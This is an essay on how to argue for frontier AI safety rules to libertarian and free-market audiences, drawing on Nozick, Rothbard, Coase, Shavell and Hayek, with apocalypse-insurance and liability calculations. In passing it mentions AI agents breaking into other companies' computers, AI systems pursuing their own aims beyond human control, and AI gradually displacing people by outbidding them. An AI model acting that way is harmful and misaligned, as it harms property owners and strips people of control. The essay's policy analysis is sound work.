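# Making the Case for AI Safety Rules to Libertarians and Free-Market Audiences

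## What libertarians believe and what AI safety rules would ask of them

Libertarianism is a family of political views that treat individual freedom as the highest political value and coercion as its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, libertarians hold that the law may force people to respect others' liberty, but not to serve the good of others or even their own. Libertarians apply this principle to commerce as much as to speech or religion, so they regard many ordinary economic regulations as an unjustified use of force. The wider free-market audience includes conservatives, economists and technologists who presume that markets outperform regulators but don't share every libertarian principle.

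AI safety rules are legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them). They are meant to reduce the chance that those models cause large-scale harm. Nearly all the rules force a company to do something under threat of a penalty, so libertarians start out opposed to them. But libertarians reason from different premises, so the same argument may not persuade all of them.

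### Four audiences

Rights-based libertarians begin with self-ownership, the idea that a person owns her body and her labour much as she owns a possession, so nobody else may use them without her consent. The philosopher Robert Nozick brought this view into academic debate with *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Many libertarians condense it into the non-aggression principle, which forbids initiating force or fraud against another's person or property. On this view, a "minimal state" may run police, courts and an army, but anything further, from drug laws to public roads, violates rights, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* explains. These libertarians would not accept an AI rule just because it saved many lives. Its supporters would also have to show that the company it binds was violating somebody's rights, or was about to. A state confined to protecting rights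 might still need a large bureaucracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

Classical liberals mostly reach similar conclusions by considering the consequences of policies. Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge about what people want and can do is spread among millions of them. Prices convey that knowledge, which no official could ever collect. Public choice economists added that officials also pursue their own interests, such as re-election or a larger budget. A bad policy lasts because each taxpayer pays little for it, while the few who benefit gain a lot and fight to keep it. These are claims about how the world works, so evidence can change classical liberals' minds. They already accept more government than Nozick did, including some public goods and even limited welfare payments, and they have to account for externalities, the harms to people outside a transaction.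 They would ask whether an AI rule would do better than no rule once real officials, with real incentives, administered it.

Anarchists want no state at all. Anarcho-capitalists, of whom the economist Murray Rothbard was the best known, would have people buy policing, courts and even law on the market. Lysander Spooner gave the sharpest version of the objection to statutes in 1882, arguing that a law of the state either repeats natural justice and is unnecessary, or contradicts it and is illegitimate. This objection rules out any AI statute, but not contracts, private arbitration or insurance. Anarchists also challenge libertarians who want a minimal state to explain why taxes for the police differ from taxes for other protective purposes.

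Technology-industry libertarians care less about the foundations. They believe progress comes from people who are free to act without asking permission. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) is the standard statement of this view. It argues that the law should allow experiments with new technologies by default, deal with problems if they appear, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict them. Its main evidence is the Internet. This outlook now has political funding. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a "Tech Right" that believes AI will bring abundance and that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to its main political fund, Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The label "libertarian" fits parts of this group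 loosely, because worry about China is not a libertarian premise and some of these donors have commercial reasons for their views.

The institutions that speak to these audiences do not divide along the same lines. For example, Rothbard, an anarchist, co-founded the Washington-based Cato Institute, whose analysts now comment on the wording of federal bills. Reason is the movement's best-known magazine. The Mercatus Center, at George Mason University, produces market-oriented research, the Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against federal regulation, and the R Street Institute works on free-market policy with a strong focus on technology. Adam Thierer has worked at Cato, Mercatus and R Street in turn.

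Populist conservatives share a party with many free-market conservatives, but they differ fundamentally from all four groups because they judge economic policy by what it does for the nation. *National Conservatism*, a signed statement of principles in The American Conservative, endorses private property and rejects socialism, but adds that "the free market cannot be absolute". A columnist in the Libertarian Institute's *TGIF* called that sentence ominous and unclear.

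Libertarians and right-wing populists are far apart on AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants frontier developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before deploying them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* objects that the bill would open the way to nationalisation. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), Bannon, the podcaster and early Trump ally, says he favours a regulatory apparatus, potentially something like the old Atomic Energy Commission. He also suspects that the largest AI companies want rules as a "moat" against competitors. Many libertarians suspect the same but conclude that government should do less, while Bannon thinks it should do more and trust the companies less.

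### Judging harm afterwards or requiring permission beforehand

Thierer calls the central dispute in technology policy "the permission question," which is whether inventors must get public officials' approval before they develop and release something new. Ex ante regulation means rules that a company must meet before any harm has occurred. The alternative is to let the company act and judge its conduct if somebody gets hurt.

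Suppose a developer releases a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Under an after-the-fact system, the hospital sues. A court examines what the developer knew and whether it took reasonable care, and may order it to pay damages. Under a permission system, an official examines the model before release and can refuse to allow it. The court has evidence of an actual event, while the official has to forecast. But the court acts only after patients have suffered, which damages cannot undo.

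The official's mistakes are also harder to see when he wrongly refuses a model, because nobody misses a product that never existed. If he wrongly approves one, the damage makes the news. Thierer's example is the ban on commercial use of the Internet, which lasted until 1989 and whose harm became clear only after it ended. Thierer would rather rely on education, social norms and the courts' enforcement of existing law.

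Ex ante regulation, which applies before any harm occurs, includes more than requirements to get permission. For example, a law can require a company to publish a safety plan without giving any official the power to stop a release. Much of the libertarian case against permission requirements therefore does not apply to this duty, or applies only if the duty later becomes stricter.

Libertarians accept some restraints before harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to self-owners a right to restrain someone who is about to violate their rights. Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, grants stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". An advocate of AI rules can argue fairly easily that a harm would be irreversible and catastrophic. Showing that it is highly probable, tangible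 and immediate takes evidence about particular systems, so the argument with Thierer would have to be about that evidence.

### Six kinds of rule, from least to most intrusive

One way to rank AI rules is by how far they move the decision to build or release a model out of the company's hands. In ascending order:

1. Disclosure: the company publishes its safety plans or reports incidents, as some state laws already require, and otherwise decides for itself.
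2. Liability: the company releases what it likes and compensates the people it wrongfully harms.
3. Compulsory insurance: the company must find an insurer willing to cover such claims before it may operate.
4. Audits: outside examiners check the company's models or safety procedures, in stricter versions before release.
5. Licensing: the company may not train or release a model until the government approves, and the government can refuse.
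6. Pauses: every company stops some kind of development, however careful it has been.

Most of these were active proposals at the end of 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democratic committee leaders had asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a bill to make developers liable when their systems do something that would be unlawful for a person to do. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wanted independent audits before release. Other proposals included a federal charter for AI firms, modeled on bank charters. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, telling McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that he wants a ban on developing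 superintelligent AI.

Libertarians would not all accept this order. Even a minimal state has courts that make wrongdoers pay, but a reporting duty binds companies that have harmed no one. A rights-based libertarian might therefore rank liability below disclosure. The details of a rule also matter as much as its category. Reason's writer attacks a Senate bill that would make developers liable for harm done by their users, and compares it to suing gunmakers over murders. A developer might much prefer a narrow annual audit to that kind of liability.

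### Catastrophic risk and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that the misuse or failure of AI causes very large loss of life or property. A statute needs a numerical threshold to apply that definition. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato commentary, quotes one from a draft by Anthropic: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Existential risk is the narrower chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An attack that blacked out a large part of the country for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would still be in charge of its future.

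A person can therefore accept rules against catastrophic risk while doubting existential risk, as Dean Ball does. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he describes himself as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy". He opposes nearly all AI regulation, as well as pauses and bans on development, and is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. But he wants the state to manage catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that might let attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants, and he counts national defence among the main reasons for having a state.

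To expect a destructive cyberattack carried out with a model's help, one has to believe that malicious people exist and that models are becoming good at finding weaknesses in software. Predictions of extinction or permanent loss of control depend on more claims, often including that AI systems will pursue their own aims and that people will fail to stop them. Rejecting all of those additional claims gives no reason to doubt the risk of a cyberattack.

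The beliefs also support different rules. A ban on superintelligence makes most sense to people who fear losing control, while incident reports and security tests are useful even if that fear is groundless. An advocate who opens with extinction is asking a sceptical listener to accept far more than is needed to justify a reporting rule. Ball's position still has a gap, because he defines catastrophic risk as human misuse or abuse of AI. That excludes a disaster in which a system failed and nobody meant any harm, which the broader definition covers.

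### American politics after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December, they held at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, 56 to 44 in the Senate, and 30 governorships, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Donald Trump stays in office until January 2029 and opposes binding AI safety mandates. He reminded reporters after the vote, "I have the power of the veto" (The Tribune, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*).

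Democrats still need Republican votes to pass most laws. Most bills need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. On the December count, and with no defections, Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass an ordinary bill, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to override a Trump veto.

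Those Republicans disagree with one another. Senate leader John Thune said guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). That same week, Trump said the only guardrail anyone needs is a smart president. In November, House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran as one of its three chairs. Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier models, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

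Cato was open to some federal AI legislation in these weeks. In October, Londono (2026) conceded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided it replaced the separate state laws. After the election, Londono described the veto threat as an opening for a light-touch law.

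## Whether exposing others to catastrophic risk violates their rights

For a rights-based libertarian, an AI rule is legitimate only if it protects somebody's rights. Nozick still held this view late in his career: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that a society may coercively demand only respect for negative rights, meaning rights against interference. The argument that risky AI development violates such rights has three premises:

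1. People own their bodies and their property, and nobody may damage either without the owner's consent.
2. Exposing people to a serious risk of such damage, without their consent, already infringes that ownership, even if the damage never happens.
3. Some AI development exposes people to such a risk.

If these premises are true, others may forbid the development or make the developer pay for the risk. Nearly every libertarian accepts the premise about ownership, and the premise about AI is a question of fact. The philosophical dispute is mostly about risk, because many ordinary acts might hurt somebody but usually don't.

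### Harm and aggression

Libertarians draw on two easily confused principles here. The harm principle, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. The non-aggression principle forbids only the initiation of force or fraud. Both rule out poisoning a neighbour's well, but the harm principle concerns an act's effects, while the non-aggression principle concerns the kind of act.

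Rothbard's *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) distinguishes harm from aggression. If Bob wins Susan away from Jim shortly before their wedding, or a firm ruins an older firm's trade by bringing out a better razor blade, Jim and the older firm suffer real harm. Rothbard gives them no legal remedy because nobody has invaded their bodies or property. Ripping off a stranger's hat, by contrast, is battery even though it does almost no damage. Mill wouldn't have banned the better razor blade either, but he needed a further judgment that society should usually tolerate losses from fair competition, while Rothbard reaches the same result directly from his definition of aggression.

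An advocate who mainly fears displacement cannot rely on the non-aggression principle. A model that puts illustrators out of work harms them without aggression, as would AI systems that gradually took over by outbidding people for jobs and land through lawful trade until people had nothing left. A model that helps someone release a pathogen, however, contributes to aggression, because the pathogen invades people's bodies.

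The two principles also treat risk differently. Mill counted a definite risk of damage, as well as damage itself, as a reason for society to step in. The non-aggression principle does not account for probability, and the philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised it for treating risk as all or nothing. Nozick and Rothbard both tried to work out how probability should count.

### Nozick on fear, compensation and risk

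In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary around her. He asks whether the law should forbid others to cross it or let them cross if they pay full compensation, enough to leave her no worse off than if they had not crossed it. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of the book, calls the chapter on this question central to his reply to the anarchists.

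Nozick's main reason for forbidding some boundary crossings, even when the victim is compensated, is fear. Suppose anyone may break your arm as long as he then pays you $2,000, which fully covers the injury. You would still be afraid of being attacked. The attacker compensates his victim, but nobody compensates the people who were afraid but weren't attacked. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts. He contrasts this with someone borrowing your car and paying in full for the inconvenience, which you wouldn't fear.

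He adds that letting people take something and compensate the owner later lowers the price they pay. If you would accept $100 for something and I would pay up to $500, we would normally agree on a price in between. If I may take it first and compensate you later, I pay $100 and keep the whole gain.

People campaigning on AI can't rely on the argument from fear alone, because it would let public dread of a harmless technology justify a ban. Nozick guards against this by insisting that an act must cross somebody's boundary before its effect on other people's feelings matters. He also admits that people raised among frequent attacks might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a very deep explanation. Campaigners therefore still need a separate reason to think that a risk crosses a boundary.

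Nozick admitted that he found no principled way to decide how small a chance of injury can be and still violate the rights of the person exposed to it. The obvious method is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size and set a threshold at which the risk violates rights. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates rights, which would put the threshold at a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one cent. With a threshold that low, a good deal of ordinary driving would violate rights.

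That left Nozick with three policies for a risky act: ban it and punish it even if nobody gets hurt, allow it if the actor compensates the people he injures, or allow it if he pays everyone he exposes to the risk. Compensating only the injured is by far the cheapest to administer, but it suits deaths badly because the dead can't receive compensation. Nozick suggests that paying everyone exposed might then be the next best policy, though he expected the costs of calculating and collecting those payments to be enormous.

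He was also torn about people who take risks without being able to compensate those they might harm. A society that forbade every such act would not look very free, but he asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky act for their own safety must compensate the person they restrict if the ban leaves him at a disadvantage compared with most people. An epileptic barred from driving should get help with taxi fares. A manufacturer barred from using a dangerous process gets nothing if he has other profitable ways to work, and neither does a man stopped from playing Russian roulette on his neighbour.

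A frontier developer barred from training one particular model looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic, so under Nozick's principle the public would owe it no compensation. That assumes the risk was serious enough to justify a ban, and Nozick had no way of measuring whether it was.

### Rothbard's demand for proof

Rothbard would reject the premise about risk almost entirely. He allows force only against someone who has begun an overt act of invasion, such as pointing a gun at a person. Quoting the legal theorist Randy Barnett, he says the act must be more than "risky" and must come with a specific intent to commit a crime. Training a model would ordinarily meet neither requirement, since months may pass before anyone uses the result and the company means no harm.

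Rothbard is this strict partly because he thinks the law can only move risk from one person to another. If people must wait for an overt act, they face more danger from aggressors, but less from frightened neighbours who strike first by mistake. He also thinks risk is subjective, so nobody can add different people's risks into a total for society. In *The Ethics of Liberty* he warned that once the law acts on vague future threats, any tyranny becomes excusable. Advocates of AI rules should take that warning seriously, because a government with the power to act on forecasts of catastrophe could produce a forecast whenever it wanted to use that power.

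Rothbard then requires the plaintiff to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this defendant caused this invasion. He doesn't think higher rates of lung cancer among smokers meet that standard. He thinks a court that is unsure should do nothing, because it is better to fail to act against an aggressor than to coerce an innocent person.

Of the cases Rothbard discusses, radiation is the closest to AI. Radio waves and low-level radiation constantly cross everyone's land, but he would permit them because nobody can sense them and they don't interfere with anyone's use of the land. If someone proves that they cause illness, he thinks a court should stop them. He considers smoke that people can see or smell an invasion from the start. By this reasoning, a model that might one day help cause a disaster would be permitted until someone proved that it caused harm, but the AI agents that broke into other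 companies' computers in 2026 had already invaded property.

Rothbard's scheme depends on early victims. If radio waves caused cancer, patients would fall ill one at a time, one of them might prove the cause, and a court could act before many more were hurt. A disaster that kills a million people in a week has no such early cases, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim. Rothbard's reply that life is always risky doesn't help distinguish radio waves from pandemics, because it applies equally to both.

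In his gun example, Rothbard also lets the threatened person defend himself before any bullet has touched him. He therefore lets people act against a risk if it is overt and imminent, which is a larger concession than he seems to notice. In Nozick's case of Russian roulette, the man pointing the revolver at his neighbour may sincerely hope that the chamber is empty, and it probably is. Even so, it is hard to believe that many libertarians would make the neighbour wait until the man pulls the trigger before defending himself. For them, the question is whether building a dangerous model is more like holding that revolver or running a radio transmitter, which depends on how strong the evidence of danger is and how soon the harm would come.

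Physical invasion is also a less clear test than Rothbard wanted. Econlib notes that people breathe carbon dioxide over one another. If that is too slight to count as aggression, a factory owner can say the same about his smoke, and libertarian principle offers no clear way to decide between them. *Bet On It Book Club* goes further and concludes that Rothbard's 1982 article in practice undid the hard line on pollution in his earlier *For a New Liberty*. *Addressing Air Pollution Through Property Rights and Nuisance Law* (Ritter and Block, 2023) still defends the property-rights approach, classifying polluted air as a trespass and denying that it is an externality or a market failure. Advocates of AI rules will persuade readers of that school more easily by talking about trespass than about market failure.

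### The objection from flying and driving

If imposing a risk violates rights, every pilot and driver violates someone's rights, and a principle that would forbid all flying can't be right. Walter Block, who co-wrote the pollution paper, has argued that flying over houses doesn't breach the non-aggression principle, and he also accepts nuclear power. Another libertarian, replying to Zwolinski, said that people who fear falling aircraft can move somewhere safer.

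One reply, which Nozick discusses, comes from the legal scholar Charles Fried. He suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each would gain the freedom to drive, build and travel. Drivers endanger each other roughly equally, but hardly anyone exposed to a frontier AI developer's model could impose a comparable risk on the developer. People do get something in exchange, such as better software or perhaps new medicines, and that matters to a classical liberal who is weighing consequences. But a strict believer in rights wouldn't treat receiving a benefit nobody asked for as consent to the risk.

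The advice to move also fails at this scale. A family can leave the flight path, but nobody can move away from an engineered pandemic. So a person can accept aircraft and cars and still object to a risk that is one-sided and inescapable. That answers the objection, but it does not supply the number that Nozick lacked, which is how large a one-sided risk must be before others may stop it.

### Apocalypse insurance

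Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for the damage is a form of theft. The inability to pay also weakens a company's incentive to be careful, which is a separate, economic argument. Soares proposes putting a price on the risk through what he calls apocalypse insurance.

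Ordinary liability insurance pays after the event, but human extinction would leave no claimants and no insurer to pay them. An insurance company could sell the policy for almost nothing, knowing it would never have to pay out, and the developer could satisfy a legal duty to insure without becoming any safer. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay in advance, compensating everyone it endangers for accepting the risk. This is Nozick's policy of paying everyone exposed to a risky act, applied to AI. Nozick also considered letting people sell, while they are alive, the right to compensation for their own deaths. That doesn't work for extinction either, because nobody would survive to collect the compensation.

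If each life is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figures American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the loss of all 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. The developer would owe that amount multiplied by the probability that its work kills everyone.

| Chance of killing everyone | Payment to each person | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion |
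| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

A very large technology company could raise $80 billion, and one able to raise $1 trillion could afford a risk of 1 in 80,000. Nobody could raise $800 trillion, which is several times what the world produces in a year, so a developer that owed it would have to stop. The same principle therefore works as a fee at the top of the table and a ban at the bottom. This is the idea's most useful feature for a libertarian audience, because listeners can accept the principle without first agreeing to a ban, and the argument is then about the probability.

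The calculation is crude because it assumes that people would require exactly 10,000 times as much money to accept a risk of death 10,000 times larger, and they don't behave like that. One person who replied to Soares said he would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but that if he already had $50 million, no amount would persuade him. Since the developer must satisfy everyone, a single refusal could make it impossible to buy consent to the risk.

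The sum also leaves out benefits. A critic pointed out that the scheme might forbid a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a lasting utopia. He took the 0.38% from a forecast of AI catastrophe before 2100. By valuing the world at twenty years of its output and spreading the payments over 77 years, he calculated that the industry would owe about $100 billion a year. Valuing each life at $10 million instead, with the same probability and payment period, gives nearly $4 trillion a year. A rich industry might be able to pay the first amount but plainly couldn't pay the second.

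Soares would let companies pay partly out of the wealth their AI creates, which opens a loophole. A developer that has already promised humanity 90% of whatever a superintelligent system produces could raise the promise to 91%, call the difference its premium and carry on as before.

The objections that matter most to libertarians concern power. Somebody has to decide how much expected harm each company causes, and the company must pay before it has hurt anyone. According to one reply, officials could use that discretion against many activities that a free society should leave alone. Another reply concerned what would happen to a developer that refused to pay. An agency that could imprison the developer's researchers would in effect be a state.

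Soares concedes much of this. He presented apocalypse insurance as a principle and doubted that existing institutions could run it. He would prefer a non-coercive arrangement in which nobody would trade with reckless companies, but he supports a halt enforced by states because they are the means of enforcement that exists. Apocalypse insurance is therefore a way to explain to a libertarian why imposing the risk is a wrong, not a bill that anyone could introduce.

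### Who could consent for everyone

Exposing people to catastrophic risk would not violate their rights if they all consented to it. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, sets out a principle that Nozick and his anarchist critics share: a person's clearheaded and informed consent justifies what an institution does with respect to that person. Her consent does not justify what the institution does to anyone else. A developer that endangers everyone would therefore need consent from about 8 billion people, and some of them are too young to give it.

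Nozick denies that an elected government can consent to such a risk on everyone's behalf. In his theory, a group has only the rights that its individual members hand over to it, and no individual gains a right because 51% of other people agree. By that reasoning, a vote in Congress couldn't waive the rights of Americans on the losing side, let alone those of people in India or Brazil who had no part in it.

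Requiring unanimous consent isn't workable either, because it gives everyone a veto, including people who are only holding out for more money. Nozick therefore allowed some acts without prior permission, with compensation afterwards, where asking beforehand would be impossible or hugely expensive. This exception would cover many of the small risks that software imposes. But he excluded acts that make people afraid even when they expect full compensation, and the exception makes no sense for a harm that leaves nobody to compensate.

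A defender of AI development can reply that patients waiting for a treatment AI might discover never consented to a delay. Libertarians usually answer that people have a right not to be attacked, but no right to a product that someone else hasn't built yet. This answer holds only if the development amounts to an attack. If the risk is too slight for that, a ban on it is itself aggression against the developer and its customers, so the argument again depends on the size of the risk.

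Several developers might each add a danger too small to alarm anyone, even though the total is alarming. Nozick thought people could jointly forbid the total, but he found no right that would let them choose which company had to stop.

Anarchists can agree that reckless AI development violates rights and still deny that Congress may license AI development. Warren concludes that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step, and that believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified. Someone persuaded by this would look instead to private courts and protection firms, which would have the same difficulty judging the risk.

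### Whether a disputed probability can support a rights claim

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI differ enormously, so whether a risk violates someone's rights must be judged by a standard independent of both the developer and the person exposed. If the exposed person's estimate settled the matter, an anxious neighbour could close any factory. Relying on the developer's estimate would give the most reckless companies the most freedom.

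Another reply to Soares proposed asking what a reasonable person would believe. If your neighbour stacks dynamite on his own land beside your house and insists that it's only for show, at some point you may stop him without waiting for him to light the fuse. If he is building a reactor instead, he can reassure you by publishing his precautions and letting inspectors in, and if he refuses, that is some evidence that the precautions are inadequate. Rothbard objected that "reasonable" is too vague and subjective a basis for law, but his own standard of proof has the same weakness, since he explains reasonable doubt by what would convince a "reasonable man".

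Nozick considers a bolder argument, that people who punish wrongdoers privately could be stopped because their method "isn't known not to be risky". This puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. Applied to all technology, it would be the precautionary approach that Thierer rejects, with good reason, since nobody can prove that a new product is harmless. The burden is much lighter if the rule applies only to models that testers have already found capable of helping with a specific kind of attack.

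A disputed probability can therefore support some rules more easily than others. Suppose half the experts put the risk from a model at 1% and the other half think it negligible. A ban would use force against a company that may be endangering nobody. A duty to hand over its test results would burden the company far less than a ban if the risk is in fact negligible, and the results might settle the dispute. Rothbard would say that even this duty coerces a party whom nobody has proved guilty. An advocate can reply by returning to the revolver example and arguing that if the man holding it says the chamber is empty, his neighbour is surely entitled to look.

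## The economic argument: losses larger than the company that causes them

The argument from rights has no agreed threshold for how much risk is too much. Economists have an argument that needs no theory of rights. If a company decides how much care to take but doesn't bear the losses from taking too little, it will probably take too little, and people as a whole will end up worse off. This argument suits classical liberals, but it will not persuade a strict follower of Rothbard, who denies that a gain in efficiency can justify coercion.

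### Costs that fall on strangers

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. A guide to Ronald Coase's work by Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of a business that pollutes a river. Neither the business nor its customers pay for the poorer fishing, the less pleasant kayaking or the extra treatment of drinking water. The product sells too cheaply, so the business makes too much of it.

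The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters an amount equal to the damage they cause. If a tonne of waste does $50 of harm downstream, a $50 tax makes the business bear that cost. It will remove any waste that costs less than $50 a tonne to remove, and pay the tax on the rest. The libertarian economist David Friedman points out in *Implications of Coase for Law* that the agency setting such a tax must measure the damage but not the cost of preventing it, because the polluter works out that cost for itself.

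Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed Pigou's approach. One of his cases was an 1879 English lawsuit in which a doctor who wanted quiet won against the London confectioner next door, who used heavy machinery. Suppose the machinery earned the confectioner £300 a year and the quiet was worth £200 a year to the doctor. The confectioner could pay the doctor £250 a year to put up with the noise, and both would gain. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could not have offered enough to stop him. The machinery would run either way, and the ruling would only decide whether the confectioner had to pay the doctor.

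Two neighbours can bargain cheaply, but a frontier developer could not strike a deal with everyone its models endanger. At a dollar a person, the negotiations alone would cost $8 billion. It would be no easier for the public to pay the developer to be careful, because most people would leave the paying to others if they benefited either way. Coase accepted that regulation might help where a problem such as smoke affects too many people for bargaining to work, but he added that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing is sometimes best.

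In *The limits of liability*, law professor Weil (2024) applies this to AI. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice in the matter. Weil calls this the primary market failure in AI risk.

### Why a company ignores losses it could never pay

Lawsuits can discourage a company from causing harm without a tax or a bargain, because the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. But *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this works only up to the value of what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment as he would treat one for $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases. Economists call people or companies judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages they might owe.

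Judgment-proof companies take on too many risky activities and take too little care with them. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and spends too little on running it safely.

In his model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. A company that must pay for any harm it causes, but owns only *y*, which is less than *L*, will instead minimise *x + p(x)y* (if it cares only about its average result). Because it counts only *y* of the loss, it spends too little on care, and nothing at all if *y* is small enough.

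Dean Ball gives an example in Hyperdimensional in which a malicious user launches a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. He puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening and a precaution would halve that chance, the precaution would be worth $25 billion to society (0.5% of $5 trillion) but only $4 billion to the company (0.5% of $800 billion). If the precaution cost $10 billion, society would gain $15 billion on balance, but the company would lose $6 billion by paying for it and so would have a financial reason to skip it.

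The company also has no financial reason to make an enormous disaster smaller. At the same 1% chance, a safeguard that limited the damage to $1 trillion would be worth $40 billion to society but nothing to the owners, because their company would be bankrupt either way.

The problem is less severe if companies are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the precaution saves it $4 billion. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole expected payment of $8 billion, provided a court would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care.

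| Price of the precaution | Worth buying for society? | Company under strict liability | Company under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Yes | Buys it | Buys it |
| $6 billion | Yes | Skips it | Buys it |
| $10 billion | Yes | Skips it | Skips it |
| $30 billion | No | Skips it | Skips it |

The argument depends heavily on the size of the loss. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, did about $10 billion of damage, and Ball's figure is 500 times that. If the worst realistic attack did $1 trillion of damage, halving a 1% risk of it would be worth $5 billion to society and $4 billion to the company, so the company's incentives would be nearly right. For harm smaller than the company's value, the judgment-proof argument gives no reason for a new rule.

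In *Rules for Robots*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, the economist James Broughel argues that companies often have strong financial and reputational reasons to fix problems they cause. That is true of most problems, but Anthropic's owners cannot lose more than the whole company, and the $800 billion already includes the value of its reputation. Its managers may be careful because they don't want to hurt anyone, but a less scrupulous competitor would save $10 billion.

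### Safety research as a public good

Weil identifies a separate market failure in safety research. If one company discovers how to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, its competitors can use the idea without limiting the discoverer's own use of it. It is also hard for the company to use the idea without others learning it. Economists call something with both properties a public good, and markets generally produce too little of such goods.

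Suppose a safety method costs $1 billion to develop and would save each of five companies $400 million. Together they would save $2 billion, but none would pay to develop it alone. Companies do pay for some safety research, partly because customers want reliable products. Making them liable for harm would not fully solve the problem, since each would still prefer a rival to do the research. Weil suggests funding it through prizes, other public subsidies and private philanthropy. A government prize wouldn't dictate how companies build their models, though a libertarian may object to the taxes that fund it.

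### Whether officials could know enough

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the best reason to doubt that officials could correct these incentives. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people all over the world use less tin, though hardly any of them know why. No central board could have directed this, because it would have needed to know what every user could do without. An AI regulator would likewise struggle to learn which precautions work in each company's systems and what they cost.

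But prices only reflect costs that buyers or sellers bear, so the market Hayek admired is missing for harm to outsiders. The price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce, but nothing similar happens to a model's price when it becomes more useful to attackers, because the likely victims are not buying or selling it.

Hayek also conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best available scientific knowledge, although he thought choosing them was itself a problem. Knowing whether a model can find a weakness in a power station's software is much closer to scientific knowledge than to a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half-empty. But the model's own engineers are more likely to know the cheapest way to make it safer. Hayek's argument therefore counts heavily against rules that prescribe engineering methods, and less against rules that require a test or a result.

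A tax would leave the choice of method to the company, as Friedman says, but officials would still have to estimate the expected damage. The tax should be $50 billion if the chance of a $5 trillion loss is 1%, but $5 billion if the chance is 0.1%. Nobody can currently tell which probability is closer to the truth, so Hayek's objection seems right about a precise tax on catastrophic risk, even if it doesn't show that the companies' incentives are adequate.

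### Benefits that developers don't capture

AI also benefits people who never pay for it. A new medicine may protect people who didn't buy it by slowing the spread of a disease. A developer charged for all the harm it might do, but paid for only some of the good, would build too little.

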